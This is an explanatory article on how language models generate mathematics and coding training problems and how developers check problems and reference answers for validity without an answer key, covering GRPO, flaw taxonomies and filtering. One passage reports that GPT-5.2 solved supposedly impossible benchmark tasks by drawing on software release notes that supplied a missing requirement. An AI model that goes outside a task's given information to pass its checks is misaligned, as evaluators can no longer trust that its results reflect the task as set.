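# Generating Training Problems Without an Answer Key: How Language Models' Problems and Solutions Are Checked for Validity

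## Why language models write their own training problems

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, then on tasks such as mathematics problems, programming exercises or questions about a document. People used to write most of these tasks and work out the answers, but language models now write many of the tasks.

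Each training task is a problem-solution pair, made up of a problem and the answer that training treats as correct, with or without worked steps. A program marks a model's attempts against this reference answer, even if that answer is wrong. A reference answer is a ground-truth label if a source independent of the models in training, such as a competition's official key, establishes that it is right. The generator is the model that writes problems. Papers also call it a setter, proposer, challenger or questioner. The solver is the model that attempts the problems, usually the one in training, and a single model often serves as both generator and solver.

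Generated problem-solution pairs usually come without a ground-truth label. Often nobody has checked the problem, which may be contradictory, incomplete or ambiguous, or the answer, which may be wrong even when the problem is sound.

### How a model learns from a problem

A language model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so its attempts at the same problem can differ. Generating several attempts this way is called sampling. The solver's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts whose final answer matches the reference answer.

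The older way to train on a problem and its solution is supervised fine-tuning. The problem is the prompt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the given solution a more probable continuation. The model learns to imitate everything in the solution, including its layout and mistakes. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) fine-tuned a mathematical language model on 776,000 examples with worked solutions before any reinforcement learning.

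In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the solver learns from its own attempts instead of imitating worked solutions. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a project on training open models. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models scored responses with a reward model, a second network that estimates how good a response is. *Tulu 3* replaced this model with a simple checking function. RLVR needs only a problem and a short answer, so it is attractive where worked solutions are scarce.

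The most common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath team introduced. For each problem the solver produces a group of *G* attempts, and attempt *i* receives a score $r_i$. In RLVR the score is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. (DeepSeekMath itself still used a learned reward model for the scores.) The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

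$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The result $A_i$ is the attempt's advantage. Training raises the probability of every token in the attempt if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. These changes are limited so that the model doesn't change too much in one step.

Suppose the solver makes eight attempts, each scored 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't, and two match. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each matching attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Successes get a larger advantage when they are rarer. For a pass rate of *p*, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *Question Begets Question* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is largest when the solver succeeds half the time and zero when it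 always succeeds or always fails. In those two cases every score equals the group mean, so the solver learns nothing from the problem.

So RLVR needs a correct reference answer, since that answer alone determines which attempts count as successes. It also needs a problem that the current solver gets right some of the time.

### Why checked human problems run short

For years, research on mathematical reasoning relied on two human-written collections, GSM8K with about 8,000 problems and MATH with 12,000. Much larger collections exist, but according to *Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025), researchers had to choose between small sets of good human-written problems and large machine-written sets of unknown quality. To try to avoid that choice, the team pooled about 643,000 problems from public sources and removed duplicates, multiple-choice questions (which a model can guess), proofs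 and other problems that a program cannot mark. About 204,000 remained, and the team added 47,000 more by rewriting multiple-choice questions as open ones.

Even then, checking every answer by hand was not feasible. For most of the sources, Albalak and colleagues had two Llama models attempt each problem, the smaller one 64 times and the larger one five to eight times, and kept the problem if any attempt matched the listed answer. They concede that a wrong listed answer can pass this test if it reflects a common mistake, and that a correct one can fail if the problem is too hard for both models. Although the project was built around quality, it still needed synthetic data to reach its size. The largest single source, about a third of the finished dataset, is a machine-written set of grade-school problems.

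Competition mathematics shows how small the supply of human-written problems can be. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) suits RLVR very well because its problems are hard and every answer is an integer. But when Bao and colleagues gathered the contests from 1983 to 2024, they had only 1,005 problems from four decades of work by expert problem-setters.

The supply of useful problems shrinks further as models get stronger. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) pooled about 78,000 openly available mathematics problems and had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, attempt each one eight times. Only 12.2% of the problems produced a mixture of right and wrong attempts. The model failed 6.3% every time and solved the rest every time, so roughly 88% of the collection provided no training signal for GRPO. These proportions depend on the model, the number of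 attempts and the permitted answer length. Training on 862 problems with mixed results improved the model more than training on a sample of 6,922 that kept the collection's original balance of difficulty. Filtering for such problems therefore helps, but it doesn't create more of them.

Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* that hiring experts to write or adapt problems is slow and costly, and limits the difficulty of the data to what humans can devise. Machine generation is cheap by comparison. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) describes a system that produced 37,484 tasks for models working at a computer's command line, each with a reference solution that had passed an automatic test. The tasks cost about $50 per thousand accepted, or less than $2,000 in total.

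### One problem through the pipeline

Most generation pipelines have four stages: a model writes a problem, a model answers it, a filter discards suspect pairs, and the remaining pairs are used for training. The method in *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) is a good example, and a problem from Lai and colleagues can illustrate it.

The generator starts from a seed, an existing problem that serves as an example of what to write. Yu and colleagues put two seeds in the prompt and ask for a new, self-contained question of similar difficulty with a single unambiguous answer. In the example from Lai and colleagues, the seed problem is to count the positive divisors of 6!, and the generated problem is to count the positive divisors of 10! that are perfect squares.

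Yu and colleagues then have the generator solve its own question step by step in the same response. Here $10! = 2^8 \cdot 3^4 \cdot 5^2 \cdot 7$, and a divisor is a perfect square only when every exponent in its prime factorization is even. That leaves five choices for the power of 2, three for the power of 3, two for the power of 5 and one for the power of 7, so $10!$ has 30 perfect-square divisors.

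A ground-truth label would normally be added at this point. A contest committee would have solved the problem independently and put 30 in the answer key. The pipeline instead uses whatever answer the generator wrote. If the generator had forgotten that the exponent of 7 must also be even, it would have allowed two choices for that exponent and written 60, and nothing in the format of the pair would have revealed the mistake.

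Without an answer key, a filter has to catch the errors. Yu and colleagues have a model attempt the question several times without seeing the generator's work, and they discard the pair if the most frequent final answer (the majority vote) differs from the generator's. This would probably remove a pair with a reference answer of 60, since most competent attempts would reach 30. But the filter only compares model outputs with each other, not with an answer known to be correct. Filters can also remove good problems. Bao and colleagues, for instance, reject any new problem whose answer equals that of its seed, as a simple check against copies. The number of divisors of 6! is also 30, so their rule would discard this pair even though it is valid.

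Finally, the solver trains on the remaining problems. Yu and colleagues use GRPO with 16 attempts per problem. Suppose the faulty pair had not been removed, and one of the 16 attempts made the generator's mistake and answered 60. That attempt would receive an advantage of about +3.87, while the 15 correct attempts would each get about −0.26, so training would push the solver towards the error. If no attempt answered 60, all 16 would score 0, and the pair would look like a problem too hard for the solver.

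In spite of these risks the method worked. Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and averaged its accuracy over three mathematics tests and one science test:

| Training data | Pairs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | – | 36.1% |
| Curated seed questions | 893 | 44.6% |
| Generated pairs, unfiltered | 5,000 | 53.0% |
| Generated pairs, filtered | 2,926 | 57.2% |
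| Generated pairs, filtered, larger set | 10,000 | 58.7% |

Quantity does not explain the whole advantage over the seeds, because a filtered set cut down to the size of the seed set still reached 54.2%. The gain from filtering is harder to interpret. The vote removes pairs with wrong answers, but it also removes problems that are too hard for the voting model, and the comparison does not separate the benefits of these two effects. The curated questions were only partly human-supervised, since their reference answers came from another language model, DeepSeek-R1.

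### From Self-Instruct to reinforcement learning

The pipeline descends from *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022). The team wanted to teach GPT-3, which could then only continue text, to follow instructions with almost no human annotation. They wrote 175 seed tasks, then repeatedly showed GPT-3 eight example instructions, six written by people and two from its own earlier output, and asked for new ones. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and outputs for the new instructions. Automatic filters removed instructions that closely resembled existing ones, items that were unusually long or short, and items that gave conflicting outputs for the same input, but no filter tested whether an output was correct. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the resulting 52,445 instructions, which had 82,439 worked instances.

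Wang and colleagues also audited the result by having one author examine 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one instance each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited it in 79%, and the output was correct and acceptable in 58%. All three parts were valid in 54%. These figures are one person's judgement on a small sample, with a margin of sampling error of about seven percentage points either way, and many of the tasks were open-ended. Still, the outputs were clearly the weakest part.

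Training on this material still raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of unseen language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by word overlap with reference outputs. Wang and colleagues suggest that even the faulty items were mostly in the right format or partly correct. That seems a plausible reason for the gain, because GPT-3 without this training tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive text and to run on past the end of an answer, and an example with a wrong answer can still correct that behavior. The errors did limit the improvement. When the team replaced the outputs with ones from a stronger model and trained again, the resulting model did 10% better in human evaluation.

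It is less clear that RLVR tolerates errors, since it uses only the problem and the reference answer from each pair. The move from generating instructions to generating checkable problems came mainly in 2025 and 2026. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), traces this development from Self-Instruct through CoT-Self-Instruct to systems such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero, in which the generator and solver train together and the problems change as the solver improves. R-Zero has no answer key and trains its solver on majority votes. Later designs add more checks before a problem reaches the solver. In *SynCo* (2026), a generated task reaches the solver only if a verifier finds the problem well-posed and the answer consistent, and independent solutions give the reference answer enough support.

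Language models' unfiltered output still contains many broken problems. In *Hermes* (2026), 708 of 1,141 synthetic mathematics problems, or 62%, passed a test of whether they could be solved. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that only 48.6% of tasks could be carried out in the raw versions of simulated websites that language models built for training web-browsing agents. These figures are weak evidence of whether generators have become more reliable, because they measure different things from the Self-Instruct audit and from each other, and the tasks are far more demanding than those of 2022. Developers who generate tasks on a large scale treat broken tasks as a main difficulty. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on the training of a model of that name, describes the central challenge for coding tasks as building more of them while ensuring that the rewards accurately reflect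 correctness.

Anyone who trains on generated problems needs to know how to check a problem and its solution without an answer key, and how much harm wrong answers do. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) gives an early indication of the harm. It compares a model trained on correct reference answers with one trained on answers that were all incorrect. The second model was 8–10% less accurate on mathematics benchmarks.

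## What makes a problem and its answer valid

A generated problem is well-posed if it has exactly one answer. The problem and its reference answer form a valid pair if the problem is well-posed and the reference answer is correct. Only valid pairs are safe to train on. Papers on generated problems define these requirements differently, and some ordinary-looking problems are hard to classify.

### Counting the answers that fit

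A mathematics problem states some conditions and asks for a quantity, the target. An assignment gives a value to everything the problem leaves open, and it is feasible if it satisfies every condition. Each feasible assignment yields a value for the target, and together these values form the problem's answer set. In the notation of Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, a study of whether models notice missing information, the answer set of a problem *P* is

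$$\{\,Y(\omega) : \omega \in \Omega(P)\,\}$$

where $\Omega(P)$ contains the feasible assignments and $Y(\omega)$ is the value of the target under the assignment $\omega$.

A problem is well-posed if exactly one answer fits its conditions. If several answers fit, the problem is underdetermined. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives a simple example in which Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. Any whole number fits. If no answer fits, the conditions contradict each other.

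Validity depends on the number of answers, and a problem can have only one answer without determining every unknown. If *x* + *y* = 10, infinitely many pairs of numbers are feasible, but 2*x* + 2*y* is always 20. Huang and colleagues treat the target as known if it has the same value in every feasible assignment. A contradictory problem trivially meets this condition because it has no feasible assignments. This does no harm in their benchmark, because they made most of its problems by hiding values from complete, consistent cases. Generated problems may be inconsistent, so the definition must also require at least one feasible assignment.

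*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead counts the answers that follow logically from the premises. No particular number of eggs follows from Janet's story, so that problem has a count of zero. In classical logic, everything follows from contradictory premises, so a contradictory problem has many answers on that paper's count and none on the count used here. Both counts are one for well-posed problems. When a paper says a problem "has no answer", it can therefore mean either that the premises don't determine an answer or that they contradict each other, depending on the definition it uses.

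### The erased number

Small changes in wording turn one contest problem into each of the three cases. The whole numbers from 1 to *n* are on a board. Someone erases one of them, and the average of the rest is $35\frac{7}{17}$. Which number was erased? *1982 AMC 12 Problem 28*, a page on the teaching site LIVE by Po-Shen Loh, gives the answer as 7.

To see how much depends on the words "beginning with 1", suppose the board holds *n* consecutive positive integers starting from some number *a*. After one is erased, the remaining *n* − 1 numbers have an average of $602/17$, so their sum is $(n-1)\cdot 602/17$. The sum must be a whole number, and 602 and 17 have no common factor, so 17 divides *n* − 1. That leaves *n* = 18, 35, 52, 69, 86 and so on.

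The average also limits where the numbers can lie. It is lowest if the largest number goes and highest if the smallest number goes, which gives

$$a + \frac{n}{2} - 1 \;\le\; \frac{602}{17} \;\le\; a + \frac{n}{2}$$

Doubling everything and rearranging puts 2*a* + *n* between about 70.8 and 72.8, so it is 71 or 72.

In the original problem, *a* = 1, so *n* is 69 or 70, and only 69 is one more than a multiple of 17. The numbers from 1 to 69 add up to 2,415. The 68 remaining numbers add up to 68 × 602/17 = 2,408, so the missing number is 7.

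Now delete the words "beginning with 1". Since *a* is at least 1, *n* is at most 70, and the possible values are 18, 35, 52 and 69. Because 2*a* is even, 2*a* + *n* must be 72 when *n* is even and 71 when *n* is odd. Each value of *n* therefore fixes *a*, and with it the erased number:

| *n* | Numbers on the board | Sum before | Sum after | Erased number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27 to 44 | 639 | 602 | 37 |
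| 35 | 18 to 52 | 1,225 | 1,204 | 21 |
| 52 | 10 to 61 | 1,846 | 1,806 | 40 |
| 69 | 1 to 69 | 2,415 | 2,408 | 7 |

The answer set is {7, 21, 37, 40}, so the problem is underdetermined. If the numbers instead begin with 2, then *n* must be 67 or 68. Neither is one more than a multiple of 17, so no such board exists and the problem is contradictory. A reader has to do most of the algebra to tell the three versions apart.

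The version with the deletion comes from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025), in which a model rewrote contest problems to make them unanswerable. The paper prints two responses to this version. One model assumed without explanation that the board held 18 numbers, and answered 37. The other declined to answer on the grounds that infinitely many combinations of *a* and *n* would give the same average. It was right to decline, but there are exactly four such combinations.

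How the problem can be repaired depends on whether it has four possible answers or infinitely many. One repair is to add information. Huang and colleagues measure how underdetermined a problem is by the smallest number of extra values that would always settle the answer. Here one is enough, either the first number on the board or how many numbers there are. Another repair is to change the question. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which adapts olympiad problems for testing models, replaces questions that ask for several numbers with questions that ask for a single quantity computed from them, such as their sum. "Find the sum of all numbers that could have been erased" is a well-posed problem about the altered board, with the answer 105.

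Multiple-choice options can hide a missing condition. The 1982 contest offered 6, 7, 8, 9 and "can not be determined". If it had offered only the four numbers, 7 would have been the only possible choice even with the crucial words deleted. A problem that relies on its options in this way is no longer well-posed once someone removes them. This seems to have happened to one of the supposedly answerable originals that Song and colleagues print, which asks what number of words would be appropriate for Julie's speech. The speech must last between half an hour and three-quarters of an hour, and she speaks 150 words a minute, so any number from 4,500 to 6,750 fits.

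Even qualified people disagree about which problems are answerable. Song and his co-authors had two of their own team review 300 of the altered problems, because the contest material was too hard for hired annotators. The reviewers' answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.519, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After settling their disagreements by discussion, they concluded that the better of two models had produced a properly unanswerable problem 86.93% of the time. Some of the failed attempts were problems that could still be answered, so removing or blurring a condition doesn't reliably make a problem unanswerable.

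### The reference answer has to be the one that fits

If a well-posed problem has the reference answer 60 but the correct answer is 30, replacing the reference answer fixes the pair. No reference answer can fix a problem that is underdetermined or contradictory. For example, if the altered board problem had the reference answer 37, training would mark 7, 21 and 40 as wrong, although all four numbers satisfy every condition.

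A reference answer can fit a problem without being the only answer that does. *ReverseMath* (2026) describes a generator that takes an existing problem, masks one of its values and asks for that value, so the answer is known in advance. For example, reversing "*x* = 3, find *x*²", whose answer is 9, gives "*x*² = 9, find *x*". The masked value 3 fits, but so does −3. The system therefore has a language model check whether each new problem has a unique answer, and a program then compares the model's answer with the masked value.

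Few audits measure the two requirements separately. *X-Coder* (2026) reports one that does for programming tasks, where the reference solution is a program and the label is the set of outputs a correct program should produce. Human reviewers examined 150 generated tasks and judged 90.0% of them well defined, 87.3% of the reference solutions correct, and 87.3% of the expected test outputs correct. At least four well-defined tasks therefore had a wrong solution. Between 77.3% and 87.3% of the tasks were both well defined and correctly solved, depending on how often the two faults occurred together.

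About 94% of the bad test outputs came from tasks that specified a function but no standard format for input and output, which left the tests with empty expected outputs. The team added a filter for this pattern before assembling the final training data.

### Validity, difficulty and wording

A problem can be well-posed even if nobody can solve it. The 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is one particular digit, although no computer has reached it. An invalid problem can also be easy to "solve". In the altered board problem, assuming 18 numbers leads to 37 in a few lines. The pass rate depends on both the solver and the problem, so a low pass rate alone doesn't show whether the problem is valid.

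Validity is also separate from usefulness for training. The question "What is 2 + 2?" and its answer form a valid pair, but a competent solver learns nothing from it. A reversed problem whose text reveals the masked value may also have exactly one answer and the right label, but the solver only has to copy that value. *ReverseMath* discards such problems under a different verdict from the one for problems without a unique answer.

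Clean wording is a poor guide to whether a problem is valid. A misspelt word or a missing dollar sign (which marks the start or end of mathematics in the typesetting language LaTeX) may not affect the answer. But changing "beginning with 1" to "beginning with 11" in the board problem would leave the sentence grammatical and the answer set empty.

The definition also does not require that a program be able to check the answer. Proof tasks need special treatment here because a theorem can have many correct proofs and no short final answer to compare. The natural requirement is that the statement follows from its hypotheses, and any correct proof then counts as a solution. Leaving out a hypothesis has a different effect than in a numerical problem, because it can make the statement false. For example, "If *ab* = *ac*, then *b* = *c*" is false without the condition that *a* is not zero.

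Missing hypotheses are a common fault in generated theorems. *MathlibLemma* (2026) describes an audit of 138 machine-written statements that a proof checker accepted as well-formed but models had failed to prove. Human experts also failed to prove 31 of them, and 81% of those were missing a hypothesis. At least one of the 31 looked plausibly true but would have needed a long development or a careful reformulation, so an expert's failure to prove a statement doesn't establish that it is invalid.

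Some problems have answers that are easy for a program to check but too easy to guess. Olympiads, for example, often ask whether an object with certain properties exists, and a solver can correctly guess yes or no without doing the mathematics. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* rewords these questions to ask for something harder to guess.

### Five kinds of flaw in ValiMath

The most detailed collection of flawed generated problems is ValiMath, a benchmark from Shen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*. It has 2,147 questions, of which mathematically trained annotators judged 1,299 correct and 848 flawed. It concerns only the questions and leaves reference answers aside. The five categories follow the steps of MathQ-Verify, a checking procedure by the same team:

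| Flaw | Count | Example from the annotation guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction: the text is not a genuine problem, or gives the answer away | 143 | "The answer is *x* = 3. How did we get this?" |
| Language: spelling, grammar or broken formulas | 119 | A formula without its closing dollar sign |
| Single condition: one statement breaks a mathematical rule | 171 | A matrix with entries *i*/*j*, where *j* starts at 0 |
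| Contradiction: the conditions cannot all hold | 300 | A prime number greater than 10 that is divisible by 4 |
| Completeness: the conditions don't fix the answer | 115 | A triangle with one angle of 60° and one side of 5, whose area the solver must find |

Problems with contradictory conditions have no answer, and neither do many problems with a condition that is faulty on its own. Incomplete questions usually have several possible answers. The 262 instruction and language errors are harder to classify by number of answers, because some of those questions may well have exactly one. Shen and colleagues require more than well-posedness, and a pipeline that adopted their standard would discard some problems that a solver could answer correctly.

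A problem's category also depends on the order of the checks. Annotators recorded only the first fault, so a misspelt problem with a missing condition counts as a language error, and missing conditions may be more common than the table shows. Some faults could fit more than one category. The guidelines list an integer between 2.5 and 2.8 as a single faulty condition, but it could equally be a contradiction between two conditions.

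These counts don't measure how often models write bad problems, because Shen and colleagues deliberately collected flawed ones. They had five models, from a small Qwen model to GPT-4o and o3-mini, write 10,000 questions in roughly equal numbers, based on the existing NuminaMath collection. They removed the multiple-choice questions, then had Qwen2.5-72B judge the rest to avoid paying experts to read mostly sound material. They used its verdicts to choose about 4,000 questions, aiming for three flawed questions to each correct one. At least two of eight trained experts examined each selected question independently and resolved their disagreements in a joint review.

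The experts labeled about 60% of the questions in the finished benchmark correct, so the flawed share is well below three-quarters. This suggests that the Qwen model had marked many sound questions as flawed, although the reduction from 4,000 questions to 2,147 may also have changed the share of correct ones. For the raw output, Shen and colleagues give only a rough figure from preliminary experiments, in which fewer than 30% of the questions were incorrect. They don't break this figure down by type of flaw, and it would change with the mix of models, since they included small models partly because those make more mistakes.

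Human authors make similar mistakes. *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of research-level problems written by mathematicians, rejected submissions whose conditions were inconsistent or didn't determine an answer. It reuses some of them as a test in which the correct response is to explain that the problem has no well-defined answer as written.

### Cases that strain the definition

Many problems rely on unstated conventions. The answer to "How many natural numbers are less than 10?" is 9 if the natural numbers start at 1, but 10 if they start at 0. Li and colleagues call this semantic ambiguity and distinguish it from underspecification. An ambiguous problem has several readings, each of which may have a single answer, whereas an underspecified problem, like the one about Janet's eggs, has one reading that doesn't determine the answer. In training, either kind of problem can cause a reasonable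 solver to be marked wrong for not matching the reference answer.

A workable rule is to compare the answers from every reading that a competent reader would accept. If they are all the same, the ambiguity is harmless. For instance, there are four primes among the natural numbers below 10, whether or not 0 counts as a natural number. A convention that all competent readers share counts as a condition even if the text omits it. Who counts as a competent reader is a matter of judgement, so careful authors state their conventions. The 1982 contest problem specifies that "average" means the arithmetic mean, and *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* makes details such as degrees in angles explicit.

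Different ways of writing the same answer cause less trouble in principle. The average on the board can be written as $35\frac{7}{17}$ or 602/17, which are the same member of the answer set, but the rounded value 35.41 is a different number. If a program fails to recognize 602/17, the check is faulty and the pair is still valid. Problem-setters can avoid the issue by asking for an integer. One contest problem in the collection that Song and colleagues used considers the smallest element of every 1,000-element subset of the numbers from 1 to 2,015. The average of these smallest elements is 2016/1001, or 288/143 in lowest terms. The problem asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator in lowest terms, so the only correct answer is 431. Sometimes the question requires a particular form, so 2/4 is wrong if the task is to write 0.5 as a fraction in lowest terms.

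False premises are harder to judge. *Exploring the Compositional Deficiency of Large Language Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) includes a problem that asks for the area of an equilateral triangle with a perimeter of 30 cm and a height of 10 cm. That perimeter makes each side 10 cm and the height about 8.66 cm, so no such triangle exists. Half of base times height gives an area of 50 cm², but the side length alone gives about 43.3 cm². The false height would still matter if the problem asked for the side length, because a solver who starts from the height gets about 11.5 cm instead of 10 cm.

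Some false statements in a problem don't affect its answer. Suppose a shop sells three pens at $2 each and gives away a square notebook with sides of 10 cm and an area of 90 cm². The pens cost $6 regardless of the notebook's size. Strictly, though, the conditions are inconsistent, so the problem is not well-posed. A looser definition would ignore conditions with no bearing on the target, but someone would then have to decide which conditions those are, and the triangle example shows how easy it is to get that wrong. The strict rule is safer for filtering, although it occasionally rejects a harmless problem. It doesn't require stories to be realistic. No real runner could cover 100 metres in two seconds, but the numbers are consistent and give a speed of 50 metres per second.

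The same question can be well-posed for one reader and not for another. In *SPICE* (2025), one model both writes and answers questions. It reads a document when writing a question but sees only the question when answering, so it can't answer a question about "the table" even if the document made the answer clear. *$S^3$-R1* (2026) uses instructions that call for questions answerable only with the supplied documents. Such questions suit a system that trains a model to look documents up, but a solver without access to those documents might be unable to answer them. Whether a question-answer pair is valid therefore depends on both the text of the question and what else the solver receives or can look up.

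A question can still be valid if the solver doesn't know a fact it depends on. *PIXELRAG* (2026) gives a filter prompt that accepts a question if it names the people, places or works involved, however obscure. The prompt accepts a question about the city that hosted the 2025 Special Olympics World Winter Games but rejects one about the closing date of "the goods yard" at an unnamed London and North Eastern Railway station, because the railway had hundreds of stations. *UNIDOC-BENCH* (2025) applies a similar test and accepts a question about the benefits of solar energy listed in a named government report, since a reader knows which report to find. The *PIXELRAG* prompt also accepts a question about a film's score on Rotten Tomatoes, but that score can change whenever the site adds a review, so the question must include a date as well as the film's name to have a fixed answer.

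## Why invalid problems are hard to filter out without an answer key

Without an answer key, a developer has to judge a generated problem largely by how models respond to it, and models respond to invalid problems much as they respond to hard ones. The argument has four steps:

1. Without a ground-truth label, the evidence about a pair is the generator's answer, the solver's attempts and a reading of the question.
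2. A hard valid problem and an invalid problem both produce failure and disagreement.
3. Training gains most from problems near the edge of the solver's ability.
4. So selecting problems for difficulty also selects for invalidity.

Each step has exceptions, and some of them are large enough to change what a developer should do.

### What a developer has instead of a label

The generator's answer may be wrong, and the solver may make the same mistake. A person or model reading the question may have to work through most of it to notice a missing condition, as in the example with the erased number.

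Developers can sometimes get better evidence by requiring the generator to supply code and test cases that a computer can run. The system in *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) runs them before a problem reaches the solver. It rejects output that it can't parse, code that crashes or runs too long, and problems whose test cases are too few, duplicated or all identical. These checks require no labels. The generator receives a fixed penalty for each rejected problem, and rejections became rarer as training went on. But code can run without errors and still solve a different problem from the one in the text, so this filter catches only some invalid pairs.

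Another option is to pool many weak judgements. *FUSE* (2026) combines several verifiers (models that judge candidate answers) without any labeled data. Its hardest test used 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from many subjects. Choosing among 50 candidate answers, FUSE was right 54.3% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a random choice and 51.4% for a simple ensemble of the verifiers. The verifiers' judgements therefore contain usable information, but here FUSE answered only about 14 more questions correctly than random choice. The test also left out every question that no attempt had answered correctly, and it is hardest to tell whether those questions are difficult or invalid.

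### Failure and disagreement have two causes

Three generated pairs printed by Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQ*, a study of machine-written mathematics problems, show the confusion on a small scale. A model attempted each problem 16 times:

| Problem | Generator's answer | Correct answer | Attempts matching the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest base in which the decimal number 1000 has exactly four digits | 6 | 6 | 4 |
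| Lowest possible degree of *g*, if 2*x*²*f*′(*x*) − 3*xg*(*x*) = *h*′(*x*) for polynomials *f*, *g* and *h*, and *h* has degree 6 | 4 | 0, for a nonzero *g* | 9 |
| The quadratic with real coefficients, a root at −2*i* and constant term 5 | *x*² + 9 | (5/4)*x*² + 5 | 2 |

In the second problem, the generator wrongly assumed that the term with *g* had to supply the highest power. If *f* = *x*⁴/4 and *g* = 1, then *h*′ = 2*x*⁵ − 3*x*, so *h* has degree 6 and *g* is a constant. More than half of the attempts still reached the generator's wrong answer. The only valid pair has a pass rate between those of the two invalid pairs, so no single pass-rate cut-off can keep it and discard both of the others.

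Hard and broken tasks also get mixed up in collections that people have checked. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks taken from public code repositories, and three experts reviewed each task before its release. In the audit described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found material flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, and the other 56 were apparently just hard. In one flawed task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a programmer could repair the fault correctly and still fail the tests.

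Even when a model solves a problem, the problem may still be invalid. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included details from the software's release notes, which gave a requirement missing from the task.

A failure is better evidence that a problem is flawed if the solver is very strong. *X-Coder* compares several models on its generated programming tasks. DeepSeek's R1-0528 passed every test on 23.7% of the tasks and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, on 67.0%, so many of R1's failures were due to difficulty. GPT-5 passed fewer than a fifth of the tests on only 3.1% of the tasks, and *X-Coder* treats such failures as a practical sign that a task or its tests are flawed. This is reasonable for tasks well within GPT-5's ability, but it helps less when the problems are meant to challenge the strongest available model, since no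 stronger solver exists to help distinguish difficult problems from flawed ones.

Counting only failures also discards useful information, such as the model's confidence. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited and repaired Humanity's Last Exam, and found a strong association between a model's confidence and errors in the question or reference answer. After the repairs, the accuracy of eight leading models on the questions with such errors rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on average. Much of the apparent difficulty of these questions therefore came from errors in the benchmark. A filter that used confidence as well as the pass rate might find some of these errors, but confidence alone can't show whether a particular problem is invalid.

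### Why developers want difficult problems anyway

With GRPO, a solver learns most from problems it gets right about half the time. Training only on easy problems, which it solves consistently, would avoid the confusion but teach it nothing.

Results outside GRPO also suggest that training on harder problems helps more. In *SAND-Math* (2025), a model rewrote generated problems to include an advanced theorem and a concept from another field. Their mean difficulty score rose from 5.02 to 5.98 out of 10, and fine-tuning on the harder versions raised the average test score from 72.94 to 74.39. In *CoDiQ* (2026), Peng, Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model on three successively harder sets of generated questions. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 63.1% before this training to 65.0%, 66.7% and 70.6% after the three stages. The model had also trained for longer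 by the later stages, so the gains can't all be attributed to difficulty.

However, the hardest problems available can lie beyond the edge of a solver's ability. *OpenSIR* (2025), a system in which one model writes and solves its own problems, works best at a pass rate of about 70%. When the model stopped learning to write problems, the average pass rate fell from 72.2% to 64.6% and became far more erratic, and the solver did worse. A solver often learns nothing from very hard problems. *SWE-growth* (2026) reports that a model training on generated software repairs failed every attempt at 47 of 63 tasks.

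Aiming for a pass rate of 70% should weaken the link between difficulty and invalidity, since few faulty pairs produce answers that agree so consistently, though the polynomial problem with nine matching attempts shows that some come close. A developer who discards every problem with a pass rate of zero will also lose good material. In *SWE-growth*, a stronger model solved some of the tasks that the solver had failed to solve. After brief fine-tuning on the stronger model's solutions, the solver began to solve three of the five such tasks that the team retested some of the time.

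### Selecting for difficulty

In an invented example, a generator writes 1,000 problems, 800 valid and 200 invalid. A filter flags a problem if the solver's attempts disagree with the generator's answer. It flags 20% of the valid problems, mostly the hardest, and 80% of the invalid ones.

The filter therefore marks 160 valid and 160 invalid problems. The ratio of invalid to valid among them is the original ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two marking rates:

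$$\frac{200}{800} \times \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1$$

If a developer trains on the 320 marked problems because they look hard, half of the training set is invalid, compared with a fifth of the original set. Discarding the marked problems instead leaves 640 valid and 40 invalid problems. This lowers the invalid share to 5.9% but also removes 160 valid problems, most of them among the hardest.

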